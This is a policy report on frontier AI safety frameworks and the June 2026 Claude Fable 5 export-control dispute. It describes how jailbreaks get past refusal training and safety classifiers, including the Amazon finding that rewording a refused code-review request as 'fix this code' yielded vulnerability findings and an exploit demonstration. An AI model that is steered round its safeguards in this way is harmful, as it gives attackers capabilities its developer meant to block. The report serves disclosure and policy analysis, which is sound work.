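# What frontier AI developers must do when a government or trusted partner asks them to fix a safety flaw

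## Safety frameworks, jailbreaks and who reports them

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many publish safety frameworks describing how they assess and reduce severe risks from their models, above all the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

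Developers test a model against the framework before general availability, when the model opens to the public or to all customers instead of a vetted group. After release, outsiders probe the model's protections and regularly find ways past them. The developer's obligations then depend on what it has promised and what else the law requires.

### Thresholds and safeguards

Under most frameworks, the developer names in advance a capability that would make a model dangerous, tests new models for it, and commits to having stated safeguards in place if a model reaches it. A safeguard is any measure that stops people from misusing a model's dangerous capabilities. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) added that a company should prepare to pause development or release if a model reaches that capability before the safeguards are ready.

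Anthropic's May 2025 policy is typical. A model met its weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a model needed safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic took this to mean finding the most likely routes by which AI could help someone get such a weapon and putting significant obstacles in those routes.

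OpenAI defined its comparable threshold by how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021. When someone breaks a safeguard, it also matters how much the break helps an attacker beyond the tools already available. This capability gain can be close to zero if a search engine gives the same answer.

METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards for released models. Nine define capability thresholds, and nine give conditions under which the developer would halt a planned release. METR sorted the contents under nine headings, none of which is for repairing a safeguard that fails after release. The thresholds also vary from company to company, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) criticises developers for setting them ad hoc, with little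 justification.

### How frameworks arose

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its policy to 19 September 2023. The White House had already secured voluntary commitments from seven companies that July. They agreed to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, including through bug bounties, which are payments for reported weaknesses (Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023). Eight more companies joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

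Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them, including Amazon, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai. Four more joined later. The commitments, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are voluntary. Signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

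In both sets of promises, the companies agreed to encourage outsiders to report flaws, but not to fix what they report. The White House came closest to addressing fixes when it explained that a good reporting mechanism lets issues be "found and fixed quickly", but it gave this as the reason for having the mechanism. The Seoul text could lead to fixes indirectly. Signatories promised to keep checking whether their safeguards are adequate, and to deploy further only if they judge the remaining risk to be below the threshold. A report of a serious flaw could change that judgement, though the decision remains the developer's.

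The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with a safety framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted twelve in September 2026. METR's list of companies with a framework includes ten of the sixteen original Seoul signatories. The other six are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Zhipu.ai, now Z.ai, still had no published framework, and neither did its Chinese competitors DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud.

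Developers also revise their safety frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* lists Anthropic's at version 3.4. Zhu compared successive versions from seven developers and found 306 material changes to existing commitments, of which 230 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Anyone who wants to hold a developer to its framework therefore has to establish which version was in force at the time.

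### Safeguards on a released model

The innermost safeguard is refusal training, which trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they score as dangerous. Developers also limit who may use which capabilities and monitor use for signs of abuse.

In October 2024 Anthropic described how it planned to stack such layers for its more dangerous models:

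- Access controls would fit the safeguards to the user, so that a vetted safety tester could work with looser ones than the public.
- Classifiers would score each request, and would score the answer piece by piece as the model produced it, so that the system could cut off a dangerous answer midway.
- Slower monitoring would run afterwards, with a cheap model scanning conversations and passing suspicious ones to a stronger model.
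- A rapid-response procedure would deal with attacks that got through all of this, mainly by retraining the classifiers.

A patch is a change to the safeguards that blocks a reported attack. Anthropic said that when it could not patch immediately, it would keep the ability to strengthen the model's standing instructions in the meantime. It labelled the whole description non-binding.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from written rules that allow the model to help with college chemistry but not with making the most tightly restricted chemical weapons.

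### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unblocks a single specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Suppose a homework tutor model is meant to give hints and never finished answers. A pupil pastes in a quadratic equation with the last line of the solution missing, asks the tutor to proofread it, and gets the missing line. If this works only for quadratics, the jailbreak is narrow. Another pupil finds a page of text that, placed before any question, makes the tutor give finished answers in every subject. This jailbreak is universal. Many real cases fall between the two, and Anthropic has noted that developers and governments lack an agreed scale for how severe a jailbreak is.

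Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because they expect attackers to need many answers. Anthropic assumed in 2025 that someone building a weapon with a model's help would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a trick that unlocks one answer would help them little. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, where one working piece of attack code may be enough. Governments can also respond to jailbreaks that developers consider narrow. In June 2026, according to the think tank CNAS (2026), the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak that the company called narrow.

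### Why a jailbreak is not a software bug

Much of the vocabulary for reporting jailbreaks comes from computer security, but jailbreaks are only partly like software vulnerabilities. A software vulnerability can usually be traced to a specific place in the code. For example, a program might fail to check the length of its input, which an attacker can exploit. A programmer corrects the faulty lines, confirms that the attack no longer works, and sends users an update.

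A developer usually can't fix a jailbreak by correcting a line of code. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and a classifier learns from examples where to draw the boundary between safe and dangerous text. To patch a jailbreak, the developer typically adds examples of the attack and retrains the classifier, which shifts the boundary. The attacker can then reword the prompt, translate it, wrap it in a story or spread it over several messages, and one of these variants may land on the permitted side. If the developer shifts the boundary far enough to catch them all, the classifier also starts to block legitimate questions, such as those from a chemistry student.

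Government tests of OpenAI's products, summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon, found both kinds of flaw. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users. Under certain conditions, an attacker could use them to take remote control of a session and impersonate the user. The attack relied partly on conventional security flaws, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested safeguards against biological misuse in repeated rounds and found more than a dozen weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing the product, its enforcement of usage rules and the training of its classifiers.

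Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term effort across several disciplines, and it excludes them from its vulnerability programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) disagree. They argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and that some methods use a few examples to block a whole class of attacks. Both can be right if Google means the general weakness and its critics mean a particular attack. Research by one of the two critics supports that reading. By combining publicly known techniques, it found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, so a developer that blocks one may still have many left to fix.

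No developer claims that its safeguards are fully robust. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) says that safeguards had improved, but UK AISI still found a way around those of every system it tested. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks and that universal ones will probably be found in time, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Nobody can therefore currently meet a demand to make a model impossible to jailbreak. A workable demand has to be narrower, such as one to block a particular attack and its close variants.

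### Who reports flaws

Some jailbreaks are found by trusted partners, which are outside organisations with special access to test or use a developer's model. One is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary and says the companies gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Independent evaluators such as METR and FAR.AI, a nonprofit that Gleave leads, also test models by arrangement with developers. Business partners report jailbreaks too, especially the cloud companies that sell access to other firms' models. Researchers at Amazon, one such company, were among those who reported the Fable 5 jailbreak.

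Independent researchers and ordinary users lack the standing of a government or trusted partner. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only reply was automated. Users of Google's products can press a thumbs-down button, but it gives them no room to explain how a jailbreak works. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting any kind of vulnerability.

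A report is a notice to the developer that a flaw exists. In a safety request, a government or trusted partner also asks the developer to fix, restrict or withdraw the model. Withdrawal means taking a released model off general availability, temporarily or permanently.

### Promise, law and power

Saying that a developer "must" act on a report or request can mean that it promised to act, that a law requires it to, or that someone can make it act, and often only some of these are true. The Seoul commitments are promises without legal force. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a promise in a framework can become a legal duty, but that duty covers only what the developer wrote.

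A government may be able to compel a developer that has broken no promise. The US government used export-control powers against Fable 5, and those powers do not depend on anything in Anthropic's framework. Most people who report flaws have no comparable power. FAR.AI tests models for many frontier developers before release and has personal contacts at others, yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the companies dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetable for updates and do not guarantee that they will act.

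## The Claude Fable 5 dispute of June 2026

Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Amazon's chief executive told the US Treasury secretary about it, and by the following night Anthropic had switched the model off for every user. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), this was the first time the US government had used export controls, which restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners, to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

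### From release to restoration

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the model as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available, with safety classifiers meant to block that ability. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted partners use Anthropic's models to find and repair software flaws.

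Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government several times that the release was coming, and that officials did not object. A person close to the company told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had approved the deployment after joint testing. This is a stronger claim, since officials who did not object may not have approved the release.

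Officials were already uneasy about Anthropic's handling of Mythos. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to the model. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the entity, a global telecoms firm, without any such threat.

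*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs how the jailbreak reached officials. Amazon's researchers found it while stress-testing Fable 5 and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos, and he did so that day. Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. Nolan notes that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so Amazon may not have started all this on its own initiative.

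The two sides disagree about what happened during most of Friday 12 June. The documentary record begins at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, when Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times, he forbade Anthropic to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world without a licence from his department, threatened criminal and civil penalties, and gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters also saw a copy, and Freifeld reported that Lutnick gave a general reason, an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the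 concern, which is consistent with both reports.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer running a script to see when Fable 5 would stop answering, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Herrera and Nolan report that talks had reached an impasse by 16 June, amid press accounts that officials were insisting on guardrails nobody could bypass. The impasse did not last; Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes intense, daily talks in the two weeks to 26 June.

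On that day Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, and to its own foreign employees. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first, but only for users on a government-approved list.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 either, but it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners would get it.

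### Whether the government asked for a fix

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and the administration's former AI czar, published the best-known version of the government's case on X on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his post. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had come forward with a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He said the administration "reluctantly" imposed the controls only after that refusal.

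In its 12 June statement, Anthropic did not mention any request before the letter. The company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that such a finding should not lead to recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users. People close to the company told reporters more about the day.

| | Administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
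| What officials asked for | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Sacks | Take both models down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios |
| Who asked | "The administration", with Bessent on at least one call, according to Politico | "The government", with no official named |
| Form | Hours of conversation, beginning early on Friday | A call at 1 p.m. |
| Time allowed | No deadline mentioned | 90 minutes |
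| Reason given | A jailbreak that unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities | A "national security threat", without further details |
| Anthropic's answer | A refusal | An argument about severity, but no refusal to resolve the issue |

Sacks's account is second-hand. He said he believed it to be true after talking with people inside and outside government. Anonymous officials support the core of it. One told Axios that officials had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model, which is a request to withdraw it, not necessarily to repair it. A source familiar with the administration's thinking later told Axios that Anthropic's opening position was that the issue was not real and it would do nothing. Herrera and Nolan, who drew on interviews with more than half a dozen people on various sides, report the demand to fix or remove the models as fact.

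Officials therefore very probably did make a safety request by phone before the letter arrived. It is much less clear that Anthropic had a real chance to meet it with a patch, because a company can switch a model off in 90 minutes but can hardly retrain a classifier and test the result in that time. The deadline seems to have been loose in practice. Counting from the 1 p.m. call, it would have expired almost three hours before Lutnick's letter, and Herrera and Nolan describe frantic calls after the ultimatum. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) treats the 90 minutes as the time allowed for complying with the letter. That does not fit the Anthropic source's chronology, or the more than four and a half hours that Fable 5 stayed online after the letter came.

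The two sides may also have understood the same conversations differently. Amodei and his colleagues told officials that the jailbreak was relatively simple, that other models could achieve the same thing, and that it did not show a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. A source familiar with the government's thinking saw this as a "lack of seriousness" and told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". A company that keeps arguing that no fix is needed is declining to make one for the time being, but this doesn't establish what Anthropic would have done if it had been given a written finding and a few days to respond.

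Anthropic's complaint about verbal evidence also needs qualifying, because the company already knew about the jailbreak. Amazon had told it about the technique, and by the evening of 12 June Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order. But it lacked the government's own explanation of why the technique was dangerous.

The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason for the export limits. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic responded that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. If Albergotti's source is right, a patch alone might not have satisfied the government, and Anthropic could not have known this.

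Some observers thought Anthropic was right about the jailbreak but should still have taken Fable 5 down. The commentator thezvi argues in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there was no jailbreak at all. Thezvi also argues that the White House needs the power to demand that a model go offline for a good reason, and deserves some deference when it asserts an emergency.

### What the Amazon researchers found

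Anthropic gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities. She believed she was the only outside expert to have read it, and she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Moussouris describes the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted others. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Anthropic's less capable Opus model to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. When they asked it to "fix this code" instead, it complied. They then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

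Anthropic's description sounds more serious. The company says Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a script that tests a repair often does so by attempting the attack.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Those that found the same vulnerabilities included Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic lists eight models: those three, GPT-5.4, and its own Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

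On this evidence, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no added capability, since they could have obtained the same results from models already on the market. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a strong interest in the outcome. The comparison also covers only the tasks in Amazon's report, so it does not show how much the same prompt would yield on harder code, where Fable 5's greater ability would matter most. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, while administration officials maintained that it unlocked dangerous ones. Outsiders had little basis for assessing the officials' view because, as Just Security noted at the time, the government had not made public its order or the reason for it.

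Moussouris denies that the technique was a bypass. She argues that people who defend software need to ask a model to repair code and test the repair, and that no developer can remove that ability without making the model worse at defence. But Fable 5 refused to look for the flaws under one wording and in effect found them under another, which fits the usual definition of a jailbreak. Anthropic accepts that the prompt got past its safeguards. It says it deliberately sets its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and that the Amazon prompt got past only this margin. It still retrained a classifier to block the technique, although the change interrupts more legitimate coding work.

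CAISI, which belongs to the department that imposed the controls, tested the safeguards before and after this change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that the safeguards "are extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of their view, and it concerns the safeguards as a whole, so it does not show how dangerous the Amazon technique was. If the summary is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his first letter.

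Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. It also supplied much of Anthropic's cloud computing and took part in Glasswing. On 9 June its cloud business, AWS (2026), advertised Fable 5 to customers as having "strong safeguards designed to make it safe for broader use". But Amazon also competes with Anthropic and has a safety framework for its own frontier models. The shutdown hurt a rival, but it also hurt Amazon's investment and its cloud customers, so Amazon's interests alone do not establish a motive. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether Jassy expected export controls to follow from his remarks, and Amazon would not discuss its conversations with the government.

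Amazon's testers later worked with Anthropic on the improved safeguards. Amy Herzog, AWS's security chief, wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the model now offered much stronger reasoning without giving adversaries "significant new security capabilities". Her endorsement is somewhat credible because Amazon had reported the flaw, but Amazon was also about to resume selling the model.

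### The terms of the settlement

Lutnick addressed his letter of 30 June to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, and not to Amodei, who had received the first one. He based the withdrawal of the controls on his department's evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted to the wrong users. Spencer Fane lists three undertakings by Anthropic in the letter:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
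- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models;
- to inform the government of malicious activity.

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments" (quoted by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters). The first condition does not depend on anything Anthropic does. Spencer Fane points out that the specific terms of the commitments remain undisclosed, and that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

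The arrangement also seems hard to reconcile with the president's executive order of 2 June, which disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but criticised the policymaking as ad hoc and transactional. In an August letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) likewise called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable".

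Anthropic published four commitments of its own on the same day as Lutnick's letter. They combine existing work with new proposals and are more detailed than the three undertakings.

| Subject | What Anthropic committed to do | What can be checked |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Give designated government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Let them evaluate both before broad release, with Anthropic staff assigned to help. | Whether a government partner tested a given model and its safeguards before release. Anthropic sets no minimum testing period and does not define a material advance. |
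| Information sharing | Quickly investigate and triage significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and notify officials. Share the resulting safeguards for independent testing. Provide threat intelligence reports before publishing them, and join a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. | Whether Anthropic joined the clearinghouse and sent its reports in advance. "Quickly" and "significant" have no stated meaning. |
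| Joint research | Substantially expand joint work on AI security. Create dedicated teams for shared government priorities, provide a significant amount of computing power, and make its safety and testing expertise available. | Whether the teams exist. Anthropic gives no figure for staff or computing power. |
| A common standard | Work with government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation, and contribute evaluations, tools and best practices. | Whether Anthropic contributed anything. It gives no date for the standard. |

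Early access, advance copies of reports and membership of the clearinghouse are the easiest items to check, because each either happens or does not. Moussouris wrote in July that the White House had launched a federal clearinghouse that month, so membership could be checked within weeks. For most of the rest, only Anthropic and its government partners would know whether the company had complied, unless one of them published the details. Of Lutnick's three undertakings, the duty to report malicious activity is the most concrete, but officials could detect a breach only if they learned of the activity from someone else.

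None of the seven promises requires Anthropic to patch a jailbreak or withdraw a model when the government asks. The promise to address security risks comes closest, but its published wording includes no deadline and no test of success. The promise on information sharing presupposes that Anthropic will build new safeguards after a significant jailbreak, but it also includes no deadline. Anthropic's only promise of immediate action appears elsewhere in the same announcement, in a proposed scale for grading jailbreaks, and applies only to the most severe class.

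## Reading a framework for what it promises after release

Anthropic's safety framework might require it to patch a jailbreak even though the June undertakings do not, since a developer can promise more in its own policy than officials have asked of it. Checking this takes close reading because Anthropic's policy is 21 pages long, one of OpenAI's two frameworks is 20, and only a few sentences in each concern a safeguard that fails after release.

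### Five questions for the text

Someone who wants a developer to repair a released model needs to find five things in the framework:

- what event triggers action;
- what action the developer promises;
- by when;
- who decides;
- whether a request from outside the company has any standing.

The maker of the homework tutor, our earlier example of a model that should give hints and never finished answers, could write, "If a school reports a prompt that produces finished answers, we will block it within seven days or take the tutor offline, and an outside examiner will confirm the fix." A reader can answer all five questions from that sentence. If the maker instead wrote, "We are committed to continually improving our protections against misuse," a parent might find it just as reassuring but couldn't answer any of the questions from it.

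The verbs also show how firm a commitment is. A developer that writes "will" has made a promise, while "expect", "aim" and "plan" describe what it hopes to do. "Should" often introduces advice to the whole industry, and "may" leaves the developer free to do nothing. Qualifiers can undo a firm verb, since a company that "will" act "as appropriate" has kept the decision for itself. Firm wording may still have no legal consequences, and soft wording may have some.

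One company's commitments cannot be inferred from another's framework. METR found common elements across the industry's frameworks but stressed that each policy takes its own approach to managing risk. Anthropic and OpenAI are useful to compare because OpenAI's frameworks cover cyber misuse, the subject of the June dispute, while the thresholds in Anthropic's current policy do not.

### Anthropic's promise before and after version 3

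Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The policy has always been voluntary, but Anthropic used to open it with a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) begins by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protections. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), describes it as "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks".

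Version 2.2 also contained the nearest thing to a duty to fix jailbreaks, a requirement called rapid remediation. Before releasing a model that met the weapons threshold, Anthropic had to show that it would find and repair breaches of the deployed system, including jailbreaks, fast enough that the model would not meaningfully help an attacker cause a catastrophe. The requirement set no number of days, but a repair that came too late to prevent such help would fail it. Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the requirement, and an outside request had no special standing. Still, a researcher with a universal jailbreak for biological weapons could have pointed to this clause and asked how the company was meeting it.

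Version 3.0 replaced the requirement with a table of dangerous capabilities. For each capability, one column lists the plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and the other lists more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

For models that could help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, the company's own column begins, "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections". ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for the package of safeguards it already applies to such models. The package includes classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, and bug bounties and other testing to keep assessing the threat from jailbreaks.

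This promise is firm, but it sets a minimum level of protection and does not require a response to any particular failure. Even Anthropic's first classifiers let some attacks through, so a new jailbreak alone does not show that the current classifiers have fallen below that level, and the policy gives no measure for comparing the two sets. A developer could leave a reported jailbreak open for months and still keep this promise, as long as its classifiers stopped enough other attacks.

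The recommendation in the neighbouring column is more demanding. A developer should be able to argue strongly that its products will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic thinks this will probably require safeguards that are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Fast repair matters here because an attacker cannot sustain a bypass that the developer closes within a day. The idea behind rapid remediation is therefore still present, but as a recommendation. Anthropic writes that it expects to meet this standard continuously, but "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

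That caveat is honest, but a developer can promise to respond without promising to succeed, just as a fire brigade can promise to send an engine within ten minutes without guaranteeing that no house will burn down. Version 2.2 came closer to promising a response. The unpredictability of attackers explains why Anthropic won't guarantee the result, but not why the policy no longer requires prompt repair.

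A footnote weakens the table further. In it, Anthropic says its column summarizes commitments made elsewhere in the policy and in associated documents, and adds no new plans. One of those documents is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". Another source is the policy's section on Risk Reports, the public assessments of its models that Anthropic promises to publish every three to six months. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic will either keep its practice in line with the description or track and report noteworthy changes. It also says it "should make a strong attempt" to stop lasting changes from significantly increasing risk. So if a safeguard weakens, Anthropic can keep the firm part of its promise by reporting the change instead of repairing the safeguard.

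Disclosure can also be slow. Since July 2026, each report has described the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If someone finds a jailbreak the day after that date, Anthropic could leave it out of the report it is about to publish and first mention it in the next one, about seven months after the discovery. Anthropic also promises earlier updates when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model or internally uses a model with significantly greater risks of certain kinds, but not when a safeguard fails on an existing model.

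Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any release that depends on it. The company usually asks trusted external parties for feedback on a draft Risk Report. It must obtain a full external review if a report covers a model past its threshold for automated research and omits important information. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but does not judge the substantive results.

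If an employee reports a possible breach of the policy, Anthropic will "promptly investigate" and take corrective action if it confirms the breach. A government, cloud partner or independent researcher with a jailbreak to report has no equivalent route. An employee could report it on their behalf, but only if it pointed to a breach of the policy, and for the reasons above an unpatched jailbreak often would not.

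### Whether Anthropic's policy covered the Fable 5 jailbreak

Anthropic lists four thresholds in version 3.4:

- help for people with basic training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- expertise that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones;
- AI systems that hold enough access and trust to commit serious sabotage;
- AI that could automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams.

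None of these thresholds covers a user who wants help with a cyberattack. The recommendations for the fourth come closest, because under them a developer should show that no user has become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, which would include harm by cyberattack. But they apply only when a model could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or when AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

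The version in force when Lutnick sent his letter was 3.3, which had taken effect on 26 May, two weeks before Fable 5's release. According to Anthropic, that version revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and the rules for updates about individual models, along with some terminology. Version 3.4 followed on 8 July, eight days after the government withdrew its controls. Its changelog, in which Anthropic promises to record every difference from the previous version, has five entries:

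| Subject | Change from 3.3 to 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Automated research | Anthropic clarified that a model does not cross the threshold if AI progress as a whole is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI |
| Access inside the company | At least 200 employees see the fully unredacted Risk Report, where previously all staff with regular clearance did |
| Date of coverage | A Risk Report may describe the position up to 30 days before publication |
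| Redactions | Anthropic must disclose, in general terms, that it has made them |
| External review | Several reviewers may divide the report between them |

Anthropic neither added nor removed a cyber threshold or a clause on jailbreaks, so neither version required it to respond to the Amazon finding. The older rapid-remediation clause would not have applied, since it was part of the safeguards for the weapons threshold. The policy's thresholds did not require the classifiers that blocked cyber misuse on Fable 5.

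In June 2026, the Responsible Scaling Policy contained no promise to fix the Amazon jailbreak, though Anthropic could still have had duties over cyber misuse outside the policy. Anthropic calls the policy one part of its approach to safety and limits it to the catastrophic risks it considers most important. It deals with wider statutory requirements in separate compliance documents. It can also choose to analyse cyber threats in its Risk Reports, which must cover the dangers in the policy "at a minimum".

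The omission is odd because Anthropic rated the underlying model's cyber abilities so highly. One possible defence is that Anthropic reserves the policy for catastrophes, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and that most cyberattacks are far less severe. But OpenAI also sets a high bar for severe harm, and still includes cyberattacks.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

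OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented route. By severe harm, OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

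In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for instance by finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities automatically. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. If OpenAI had built a model like Fable 5, it would very probably have rated the model at least High, and a jailbreak that unlocked those abilities would have involved a risk the framework covers.

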